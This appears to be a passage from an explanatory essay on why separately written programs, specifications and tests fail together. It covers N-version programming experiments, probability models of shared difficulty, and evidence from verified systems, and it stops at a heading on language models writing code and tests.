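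Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only when the versions make similar errors at the same time, and that a majority failing in different ways should not count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an output when it needs one has also failed. Joseph's definition is the relevant one for comparing a specification with its code, because two different wrong answers still reveal that something is wrong. The distinction made no difference in this experiment. Voting separately on each of the 241 values gave the same results as before, which suggests that versions failing together were usually wrong about the same values. Each value is either true or false, so two programs that are both wrong about it must give the same answer.

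The critics also complained that the experiment was too small. Its specification was 6 pages long and one student's program only 327 lines, against 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines in the critics' latest study. Knight and Leveson pointed out in their reply that both studies were small by industrial standards. They added that the critics' specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the programmers little room to write different programs.

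The two sides were largely defending different claims. Avizienis had conjectured only that similar errors would be improbable, while Knight and Leveson had tested the stronger assumption that versions fail independently, which some practitioners used in their reliability calculations. The difference matters because aviation regulators require failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours of operation. Knight and Leveson held that no one had shown N-version programming could guarantee that level of reliability.

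### Six languages and a stricter process

The critics' own evidence came mainly from a study that Avizienis, Lyu and Schutz ran with Honeywell/Sperry. Six teams wrote a flight control program for automatic landing, each in a different programming language. The process fixed the points where the versions compared results and required the coordinator to send every specification change to all teams and check that they had acted on it.

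The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more, including one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. The 93 faults therefore included only two identical pairs, but identical faults made up a larger share of those found by later testing (2 of 5) than of those found before acceptance (2 of 82). Although these numbers are tiny, the pattern matches the earlier reactor experiment at Karlsruhe, in which faults from the specification outlasted ordinary slips.

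According to Bishop, the two common faults both related to the specification. They came from illegible text and from a failure to respond to a change in the specification. Careful management had removed nearly all errors except those made in taking in the text. The researchers then changed the procedure to prevent such cases. In the next experiment with this process, which Lyu and He reported in 1993, no specification-related faults turned up after acceptance testing.

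Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the six-language study had tested independence. The study reported the number of faults but no failure rates. They were also not surprised that the researchers had found so few identical faults by checking the programs against one another, "since the designs were, for all practical purposes, identical".

### The NASA experiment

A group that included both Knight and Kelly ran a larger test. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers at four universities developed and certified. The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from sensors, some of which may be faulty, and the researchers ran each version on about 900,000 inputs with different combinations of sensor failures. They compared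 failure estimates from a model that allows for dependence with estimates that assume independence. Knight and Leveson cite the study as confirming their result and stress that its development method was close to the one their critics recommended.

Ten of the 20 versions in the NASA experiment had no known faults. Among the rest, the largest group sharing a similar fault had five versions. Bishop attributes these near-identical faults largely to misunderstanding of the specification or of the problem itself. The teams had plenty of trouble with the specification, asking an average of 150 questions each, against 11 in the 1993 experiment. Unlike in the launch interceptor study, some of the shared faults came from misreading the specification, although Bishop does not separate these from faults caused by other misunderstandings. The NASA experiment is therefore closer evidence on whether a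 specification and its code may share a misunderstanding.

Because of the common faults, majority voting among three versions reduced the failure rate only fourfold on average. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible groups of three, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, while about 10 per cent reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less.

Two versions with different faults also often failed together. Both faults affected the module that decides which sensors are broken, so that later calculations can leave them out. Such a fault makes the program use too many or too few sensors, and either error gives a wrong acceleration. Both errors tend to occur when a sensor's status changes, so the two versions failed in the same bursts.

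A 1985 probability model had already shown that programs will fail together if mistakes are more likely on some inputs than on others, even when the programmers work entirely separately. In 2026 other researchers repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents and again found many more coincident failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

### Voting without independence

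Les Hatton argued in 1997 that voting among several versions may be worth the money even if the versions don't fail independently. He compared two ways to use three times the usual effort. A project could write three versions of ordinary quality and take a vote, or put all the effort into one excellent program. Hatton argued that three ordinary versions improve on one ordinary version by more than the extra effort improves a single program, and that this advantage grows as the required reliability rises. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) sets out his argument and disputes it.

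The 1986 programs illustrate the first step. The average version failed on 698 inputs in a million, and the average group of three with a majority vote failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been about 640-fold, calculated from the individual failure rates. Hatton's argument requires only the 19-fold improvement, because a single program would have to be 19 times better than the average version to match the vote. Six of the 27 students wrote programs that never failed, but nobody could have identified them in advance with a 200-case test.

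The claim about rising reliability is weaker. Littlewood and colleagues simulated a better development process by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time and recalculating the gain. They also used the NASA data, in which different combinations of sensor failures made the same versions more or less reliable. Some of their results follow, with failures given per million inputs.

| Programs | One version | Vote among three | Improvement |
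|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Launch interceptor, four worst removed | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Launch interceptor, 15 worst removed | 17 | 0.18 | 92 times |
| NASA, easiest sensor state | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA, sensor state with the largest gain | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| NASA, hardest sensor state | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

The launch interceptor programs roughly support Hatton, since the gain eventually rises as the programs improve, but it falls first, and the 92-fold improvement is based on about four coincident failures in a million inputs. In the NASA data, the gain tends to shrink as the versions become more reliable, and it is smallest where they fail least. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their own preliminary modelling allowed dependence to increase or decrease, and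 they concluded that Hatton's claim that diversity is always the cheaper route is not trustworthy. A developer would have to measure the dependence between versions, and nobody knew how to do that for programs that hardly ever fail.

These improvements are all measured by counting failures against a reference program, so the figures leave out any misreading that the reference shares. Bishop warned that too much reliance on diverse software could lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification". Where the system allows it, he preferred to put the diversity at a higher level, in a second protective system that works differently and so offers some defence if the requirements are wrong.

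## 1985 to 2008: probability models of why separate work fails together

### Inputs of unequal difficulty

A year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) explained how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. The explanation needed only the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others.

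They imagine a population of programmers who could all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs fail on x, so if three in ten get an input wrong, θ is 0.3. Later writers call θ the *difficulty function*. Inputs arrive at random, some more often than others. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is then the average of θ, weighted by how often each input occurs, and is written E[θ].

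Now choose two programmers who work separately, and look at one particular input x. The first program fails on it with probability θ(x). Because neither programmer influenced the other, the second also fails with probability θ(x), whatever the first did. Both therefore fail with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

Pr(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

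Pr(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two programs both fail on an input if their failures are independent. The variance of θ is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than independence would imply.

Suppose that 30 per cent of programmers fail on 1 per cent of the inputs and nobody fails on the rest. Then

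E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003

(E[θ])² = 0.000009

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009

Two programs fail together on nine inputs in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When the first program fails, the input must belong to the hard 1 per cent, so the chance that the second program also fails rises from 0.003 to 0.3. The second program therefore catches 70 per cent of the first one's failures, rather than the 99.7 per cent expected under independence.

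The same effect occurs outside software. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two similar coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the condition is chosen by chance, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent.

They also tried figures they thought plausible for real software. They assumed that nearly 99 per cent of inputs are ones no programmer gets wrong, that one programmer in ten fails on the hardest inputs, and that the average program fails twice in ten thousand runs. A majority vote would then need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five. The figures were guesses, because nobody had data on θ.

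The function θ counts every wrong output, including those from programs that fail together through unrelated faults and give different wrong answers. It is therefore too broad for comparing a specification with its code.

### What separating the authors leaves in place

Squaring θ(x) already assumes perfect separation, since one author's failure on a given input must have no bearing on the other's. Real projects may fall short of this, for instance if a manager sends the same mistaken clarification to both teams. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that advocates of the method might consider such separation an unattainable ideal. The variance would remain even with perfect separation, because it depends on the task and on the people who might be asked to do it. Clearer requirements or better training can make the hard inputs easier, but keeping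 the authors apart cannot.

Separation can even make misunderstandings of the requirements harder to prevent. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because they would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. In the booking service, a developer who isn't allowed to talk to the owner is more likely to misread the refund rule.

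Voting makes failure more likely when the versions are very unreliable, and also on any single input where θ is above 0.5, even if the versions are good overall. Suppose six developers in ten would take "within 24 hours" to mean the last day before the event. One developer gets the rule wrong 60 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of five is wrong about 68 per cent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee show that, as the number of versions grows, the failure rate of the vote approaches the share of inputs on which most programmers fail.

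These results are averages over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may never fail on the same input, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular system has to test that system. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. If they are not, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Narrowing that range means showing that pairs of versions almost never fail together, which takes as much testing as showing that a single system is extremely reliable. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours, they calculate that ten copies under test would run for about 114,000 years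 on average before the first failure.

### Two methods that find different things hard

The variance arises because both authors find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB. On a given input both programs fail with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging gives

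Pr(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under method A tend to be hard under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. When the two methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose each method fails 30 per cent of the time on its own hard 1 per cent of inputs. If the two sets of hard inputs coincide, the programs fail together at a rate of 0.0009, as before. If half of each set lies in the other, the rate is 0.00045, still 50 times what it would be if failures were independent. If the sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together. An overlap of 1 per cent gives the same rate as independence, so deliberately using different methods beats independence here only if more than 99 per cent of the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under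 method B.

It is much easier for a pair of programs built by different methods to beat a pair built by the same method. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[θA θB] is at most the square root of E[θA²] × E[θB²]. If two programs by method A fail together as often as two programs by method B, a mixed pair therefore does no worse than either. This result no longer holds if method B is much worse than method A. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it also does not apply to majority votes among three programs, where mixing methods can do harm.

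The review expresses doubt that anyone could justify a claim of negative covariance in a real project, and concedes that the idea may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Littlewood and Miller had calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which the review calls rather contrived.

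Using different development methods helps prevent a shared misreading only if the differences affect how people understand the requirement. If one developer writes in Pascal and another in C, both still start from the same sentence about refunds and can misread it the same way.

### A hundred thousand contest programs

For nearly twenty years nobody had enough programs for one task to estimate θ well. Meine van der Meulen found them on the Online Judge, a website that publishes programming problems and marks submissions automatically, run by Miguel Revilla of the University of Valladolid. By May 2004 it had received about 2.5 million programs for some 1,500 problems, mostly from people aged 18 to 25. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008), van der Meulen and Revilla analysed 36,123 programs for a single problem, then 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

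Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, ran each program on a fixed set of inputs, 2,500 or 10,000 for most problems, and compared the results with those of a correct program. He estimated θ for each input as the proportion of programs that failed on it, then calculated how often both programs in a pair would fail.

Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable ones, a pair failed about a hundred times less often than a single program on average. That is a large gain, but if two programs that each fail once in ten thousand inputs failed independently, the pair would fail ten thousand times less often than either program alone. A hundredfold gain means that when one program fails, the other also fails about one time in a hundred.

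Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) brought a small further gain. These three languages are fairly similar, and a greater difference might have helped more. Bishop had drawn a similar conclusion from the earlier experiments, in which the number of common faults that came from the specification seemed largely unrelated to the choice of language.

Unlike in ordinary development, the contest's programs are short, the contestants chose to take part, and most of them resubmitted until the judge accepted their program. The judge's expected answers also stand in for the customer's intent. A contestant who misreads the problem gets "wrong answer", a check that a company developer who misreads the refund rule doesn't have. The contest's failures therefore include both misreadings and mistakes in reasoning, in unknown proportions.

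### Two ways of checking one program

Because a specification is used to check a program, writing a specification and code is more like using two methods to look for faults in one program than running two programs side by side. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to fault-finding methods. It replaced inputs with faults, so θA(i) is the chance that method A misses fault i. A fault goes undetected with probability E[θA²] if two people each use method A, and with probability E[θA θB] if methods A and B are each used once.

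Their data came from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software, in which psychologists trained students either to check code by reading it or to test a program by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each looked for eight faults in each of two simulated signalling programs. All the faults were of kinds the researchers had seen at signalling contractors. The table gives the average chance that a fault escapes, calculated from the proportion of students who missed each one.

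| Who looks for the fault | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| A checker and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| A checker and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, a checker and a tester together missed fewer faults than two people using the same method. On program 2 they also did better than independence predicts, because the covariance was negative (−0.038). For example, 94 per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the checkers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of the checkers and 28 per cent of the testers missed another. On program 1 they did slightly worse than independence predicts, because the covariance was positive (0.004).

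Four of the 16 faults involved labels for train routes, which engineers work out from a track plan by applying a rule. Checkers missed these faults 70 per cent of the time and testers 29 per cent. Checkers missed the other 12 faults 33 per cent of the time and testers 55 per cent. Fieldwork at the contractors had shown that engineers made mistakes both when writing such labels and when checking a colleague's. Checkers probably did worse on labels because they had to work out the label again and could make the same mistake as the author, while testers saw how the simulated railway behaved.

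That is evidence for checking a program using a different method from its author's. But the negative covariance rests on eight faults that the researchers planted in one program, so no student could have shared the author's misunderstanding of what the railway needed.

### From inputs to requirements

None of these papers treats a specification as one of the two items that may fail. Taking the models that far is an extension of them, with no data behind it, and it involves three steps. Replace the inputs with requirements, such as the refund rule. Let s(i) be the chance that a randomly chosen specification writer gets requirement i wrong, and c(i) the chance that a randomly chosen programmer does. Then treat specifying and coding as Littlewood and Miller's two methods. If the authors work separately,

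Pr(both wrong) = E[s] E[c] + Cov(s, c)

The algebra is the same as before, with the added assumption that people get a requirement, like an input, either entirely right or entirely wrong.

An ambiguous sentence raises both s and c, so misreadings increase the covariance. A difficult calculation may raise only c if the specification can avoid the calculation, as it could for the cancellation time in minutes. The extension therefore predicts that a separately written specification guards better against miscalculations than against misreadings.

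Suppose that a sixth of all requirements are loosely worded, that six readers in ten misread each of these in the same way, and that nobody misreads the rest. A specification writer and a programmer then each misread 10 per cent of requirements (1/6 × 0.6). If they work separately, they both misread the same 6 per cent (1/6 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. If one person writes both the specification and the code from a single reading, both are wrong on the full 10 per cent. In this example, separation removes four of the nine percentage points between a single author and independence, and the other five remain because both people read the same loose wording.

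### What agreement is worth

The same figures show how much agreement between the specification and the code should reassure the owner of the booking service. Suppose a program has one requirement, and its specification and code each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Let j be the chance that both are wrong, and assume that they are then wrong in the same way.

At least one of them is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − j, where subtracting j avoids counting the double errors twice. Both are right in the remaining cases:

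Pr(both right) = 1 − (0.2 − j) = 0.8 + j

They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

Pr(agree) = (0.8 + j) + j = 0.8 + 2j

The chance that the program is wrong although the two agree is therefore

Pr(wrong, given agreement) = j / (0.8 + 2j)

If the errors are independent, j is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that the program is wrong when it agrees with the specification is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2 per cent. If both are wrong 6 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.06/0.92, or about 6.5 per cent. The chance before any comparison was 10 per cent, so agreement cuts the risk by a factor of eight in the first case but by only about a third in the second. The difference arises because the specification shares a faulty program's error 10 per cent of the time under independence and 60 per cent of the time when j is 0.06.

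Each row of the next table keeps the average error rate at 10 per cent for both authors but concentrates the errors on fewer requirements.

| How readers go wrong | Both wrong | Agree | Program wrong, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% misread every requirement | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 30% misread a third of requirements | 3% | 86% | 3.5% |
| 60% misread a sixth of requirements | 6% | 92% | 6.5% |
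| Everybody misreads a tenth of requirements | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The specification and the code agree most often in the bottom row, where their agreement is no evidence that either is correct. A high rate of agreement between separate authors may therefore mean that they are good at their work or that they make the same errors, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

The calculation depends on these assumptions:

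- The 10 and 6 per cent are invented. The studies described here did not measure either figure for specifications and code, though researchers in 2025 and 2026 did measure how often different language models fail together.
- Two wrong authors always make the same error. If they do so only half the time, the 6.5 per cent falls to 3.4 per cent.
- The comparison exposes every disagreement, as a proof against a complete specification would. If it misses a tenth of them, the 1.2 per cent nearly doubles to 2.3 per cent, while the 6.5 per cent rises only to 6.9. Better proofs and tests thus help least when shared errors are common.
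- People take a disagreement back to the owner. If they simply edit the code until it meets the specification, the finished program is wrong whenever the specification is, which is 10 per cent of the time for any value of j.
- The program has a single requirement.

The risk of error grows with the number of requirements. Suppose a program has 20 requirements, the specification and the code each have a 10 per cent chance of getting any one of them wrong, and errors in different requirements are independent. Without comparing the code with the specification, the chance that the program gets at least one requirement wrong is 88 per cent. If the two agree on all 20, that chance falls to 22 per cent when their errors are independent of each other, but only to 74 per cent when there is a 6 per cent chance that both get a given requirement wrong.

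## 1990 to 2017: checks and proofs written from the same requirements

### Checks added to someone else's program

The models of shared difficulty included no data on how often a specification and a program go wrong together. The closest evidence from human programmers is in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990), a study in which programmers wrote checks instead of second programs. A *self-check* is code inside a program that tests a condition while the program runs and reports an error if the condition is false. In the booking service, a self-check could test that the refund does not exceed the price. Like a postcondition, it describes a property of the result without repeating the whole calculation.

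The researchers took eight of the 27 launch interceptor programs and hired 24 computer science graduate students for a week. Each student worked alone and first wrote checks from only the specification. The student then received one of the eight programs, read it and added checks, with no limit on their number or placement. Each program went to three students. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the faults caught by the checks with those caught by voting among versions.

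Checks written from the specification alone were less effective than the same checks combined with others written after reading the code. This may be partly because a launch interceptor program returns true-or-false values, and neither value looks wrong in itself. Someone who knows only the specification has little to test without redoing the calculation, while someone who has read the code can also test the intermediate distances and angles. Self-checks found faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed on a million inputs, apparently because voting compares only final results.

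The launch interceptor specification was clear, and the faults that Knight and Leveson described were mistakes in reasoning, which reading the code helps to find. But when a programmer has misread a loose requirement, someone who reads the code to write a check can pick up the same misreading. The self-check experiment did not test for that, so its result does not necessarily contradict the advice to keep whoever writes a check away from the code.

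Many of the checks also introduced new faults into code that had been correct, by reporting errors that did not exist. Others tested a useful condition at the wrong place in the code and so missed the error. The students' success varied greatly.

Five years later, *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, by So, Lim and colleagues, covered four of the eight programs again and added a third method, *Fagan inspection*, in which a small team reads the code together, using assigned roles and a checklist. Three teams of two inspected all four programs, and none of the six had seen the programs or their faults before. The table counts a fault as found if any of the three people or teams found it, or if any of the votes exposed it. The four programs had 16 known faults, and the inspections found one more.

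| Method | Faults found, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Voting among versions | 11 |
| Self-checks, including the code reading that came first | 11 |
| Inspection | 14 |

The students found seven of the 11 faults in the middle row while reading the code to prepare their checks. Although three people had both the specification and the code for each program, together they missed six of the 17 faults. The data do not show how many of these six they missed because they reasoned as the programmer had.

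Pooling the results of three teams also makes inspection look more effective. Separately, the teams found 13, 7 and 2 of the 16 known faults, and they wrongly reported three correct passages as faulty. So and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the hours a team spent and the number of faults it found.

The new fault was in a calculation of the slope between two points, a and b. The supplied comparison function treated the x coordinates of b and a third point, c, as equal within its precision, so the program used c's coordinate in place of b's. The small difference between them made the slope wrong on a very few inputs. More than a million random tests had not exposed the fault. One of the self-check authors had overlooked it but had written a check that would have caught it, though none of the test inputs triggered that check.

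A separate experiment by Timothy Shimeall compared five methods, including testing, voting, self-checks and code reading. Each tended to find a largely different kind of error. This result and the railway signalling data are good reasons to use more than one method to find mistakes in reasoning. All of these researchers judged outputs and faults against a specification they assumed was right, so none of their figures include misread requirements.

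### Tests and a proof in one safety case

Safety engineers also wanted to combine different kinds of evidence. A British defence standard, 00-55, suggested supporting a claim about critical software with one argument from mathematical proof and another from statistical testing, so that a mistake in one might not undermine the other. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) examined such a pair in *Multi-Legged Arguments*. Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a full probability model of an example of this kind in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

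If the specification behind the proof is wrong, the oracle behind the tests is more likely to be wrong as well, because people usually derive both from the same requirements. Littlewood and Wright call the probability that an expert gives to a claim the expert's *confidence*, and the remainder *doubt*. Their claim is that the program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. The evidence is as good as it can be: the proof succeeds and 4,602 tests show no failure. They then assume the worst about mistakes in the checks:

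- If the specification is wrong, the proof succeeds whatever the program does.
- If the oracle is wrong, the tests never show a failure.

Either mistake can cause a *false acceptance*, in which a wrong program passes because the check is wrong too.

In their simplest example, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the proof tool never makes a mistake. Let w be the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, and r the chance that only the specification is wrong, so that r + w = 0.2. Their formula then becomes

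Doubt = (0.368w + 0.00066r) / (0.55 + w + 0.178r)

Here 0.368 is the chance that a program containing faults fails more often than the claim allows, and 0.178 is the chance that such a program passes all the tests when the oracle is right. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong (w = 0), the doubt is 0.022 per cent. If the two are always wrong together (w = 0.2), it is 9.8 per cent, over 400 times as much. The proof alone would leave the same doubt, so in that case the 4,602 successful tests do not reduce it.

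### When good news lowers confidence

Proof tools and their users make mistakes. In another example, a proof against a correct specification gives the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time, the specification and the oracle each have an 80 per cent probability of being right, and the expert's initial doubt about the claim is 21 per cent. Littlewood and Wright published the middle row of the table, and the other rows follow from their formula.

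| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after proof alone | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

Even in the top row, the true figure is about four times the 0.8 per cent obtained by multiplying 12.3 per cent by 6.6 per cent, mainly because multiplying counts the expert's initial good opinion of the program twice. In the middle row, adding the proof barely reduces the doubt left after the tests. In the bottom row, an expert who has seen 4,602 successful tests should become less confident on hearing that the proof has succeeded too.

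This is because a successful proof is weak evidence of a good program and also some evidence of a wrong specification. In this example, half of all programs pass a proof against a correct specification, and all of them pass against a wrong one. A successful proof alone raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 20 to 33 per cent. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, passing the tests is also weaker evidence of a good program.

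This reversal depends on the assumption that a wrong specification accepts every program. The developer's specification for the booking service was wrong but would have rejected a correct program at hour 3. The assumption fits a specification so weak that it excludes nothing, and one that contains the same misreading as the code being checked against it. Littlewood and Wright present their assumption as deliberately pessimistic and take no position on whether such reversals happen when real experts judge real systems.

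The paper's most encouraging example also needs care. Proof and tests each leave a doubt of 12 per cent alone, and 4.5 per cent together. The paper gives the covariance between a correct specification and a correct oracle as 0.075, but the probabilities printed beside it give −0.075. By those probabilities, the oracle is right 71 per cent of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38 per cent of the time when it is right. One would expect the opposite from two documents written from the same requirements. If the covariance is made positive and nothing else changes, the combined doubt rises to 9.1 per cent, so adding the tests to the proof removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two thirds.

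Successful tests can lower confidence even when no proof is involved. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the expert begins 99.6 per cent sure of the claim, but is only 66.8 per cent sure after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert believes that if the specification is right, the program probably fails about four times in ten thousand, which is well within the claim but should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. The lack of failures suggests that either the program is much better than expected or the oracle is missing failures, and the expert's probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent. Confidence in the claim falls because, in this example, the specification is usually wrong when the oracle is, and a program built to a wrong specification fails on about a third of its inputs.

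Littlewood and Wright found these parameters by searching numerically for odd cases, so the parameters do not show how often tests mislead in practice. Still, the same suspicion is reasonable in ordinary work when a hard program passes every test the first time, and a sensible developer then checks that the tests can fail.

### What testing cannot establish

All these results depend on how often the specification and the oracle are wrong together. Butler and Finelli calculated that measuring this kind of dependence is infeasible for life-critical systems that vote among program versions, and they also warn against inferring independence from a long run without coincident failures. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Now suppose the true rate of coincident failure is one in ten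 million hours, over 300 times higher. A 100-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no coincident failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by that factor.

Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but only where coincident failures are common enough to observe. They can never confirm it at the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli considered whether a model could instead predict the rate of coincident failure from quantities that are easier to measure. Building one would require knowing how dependence varies with those quantities, and no physical law describes this because the errors arise in people's minds. Data from less reliable programs would have to be extrapolated far beyond the range in which anyone can check the result. Butler and Finelli applied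 the same reasoning to the choice between voting and formal verification, which experiments can settle only for systems of low or moderate reliability.

### A channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so engineers claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no fault that could cause a failure. Engineers then estimate the probability that B contains such a fault, instead of its failure rate.

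Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, such as an emergency that calls for a shutdown, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

Pr(both fail) ≤ Pr(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step needs justification because, under the difficulty models, failures tend to fall on the same inputs. It holds because the second event here is B's imperfection, which is settled when B is built, rather than a failure on a particular input. If A's failure rate is known to be one in a thousand, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on the next random demand. The two channels may still fail on exactly the same demands, but the bound already allows for that by treating an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.

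If p_A is one in a thousand and p_B is one in a hundred, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. With this modest claim about B, the bound is a hundred times lower than for A alone, without anyone having to observe a coincident failure.

The difficulty returns because nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. An assessor has to average their product over everything that the two values might be, and if a reason to doubt one channel is also a reason to doubt the other, the average of the product exceeds the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that something has spoiled both channels, in which case they assume that the system fails. The bound then becomes roughly

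C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the remaining cases. A requirement that both teams misread is an obvious candidate for C. With the figures above, a C of one in a thousand raises the bound from 0.00001 to about 0.00101, which is worse than the estimate for channel A alone. The second channel can then be almost worthless on paper even if the proof of B is flawless.

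A channel is perfect here if it never fails in operation, however long it runs. Failure is judged by what the system ought to do, so perfection is a stronger claim than meeting the specification. A proof that the channel meets its specification is evidence of perfection, but an assessor still has to allow for the chance that the specification is wrong. The refund method in Dafny meets its specification for every booking but is imperfect, because it refuses the refund at hour 3. If one in ten specifications contained such a mistake, p_B could not reasonably be one in a hundred, however good the proofs were.

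The estimate for channel A has a similar weakness because it comes from tests, which need an oracle. If the testers based their expected results on the same misreading of the requirement, A's measured failure rate is too low.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington, reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems that had been proved correct. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. The three systems were IronFleet, written in Dafny at Microsoft Research, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified with the Coq proof assistant. The researchers found the bugs by reviewing the code and testing the running systems. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to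 clients, and others invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give.

In the notation that Sion and April borrow from Zave and Jackson, the proof has to show that the program satisfies its specification (P ⊨ S), and S is sufficient to meet the requirements only if the assumptions W hold.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | What it undermined | Shared misreading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The assumptions, W | No, the proof did not cover this code |
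| Tools used to run the verification | 2 | The proof that P ⊨ S | No, the check itself was unreliable |
| Specification | 3 | The link from S to intent | Only if the code contained the same mistake |

The researchers found no bugs in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered and which are a common source of trouble in unverified systems. Most of the errors were just outside what the proofs covered. For instance, a verified program may assume that the network behaves in a certain way, while the unverified code that handles the messages does not ensure this. Such an error can occur even when the specification and the code do not share a misunderstanding, and the proof would not expose it.

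The three specification bugs are the only candidates for a shared misreading, but they look more like weak specifications, in which a guarantee that readers would expect was missing or had no effect. Calling them shared misreadings would require evidence that the programmers had misunderstood the guarantee and built the wrong behaviour.

The split of 11, 2 and 3 is not a general rate, because 16 bugs from three research prototypes are a small sample, and code review and testing find crashes more easily than they find a mistaken idea of what the system is for. Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit, PK, that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code and automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

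The systems' requirements also came from a different source than the booking service's. The verification specialists who wrote the systems started from published definitions of consistency, which reviewers could look up and compare with the specification. A developer who asks a language model to write the formal specification, as researchers did in the 2020s, often starts from a sentence or two of English.

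## 2022 to 2026: language models that write the code and its tests

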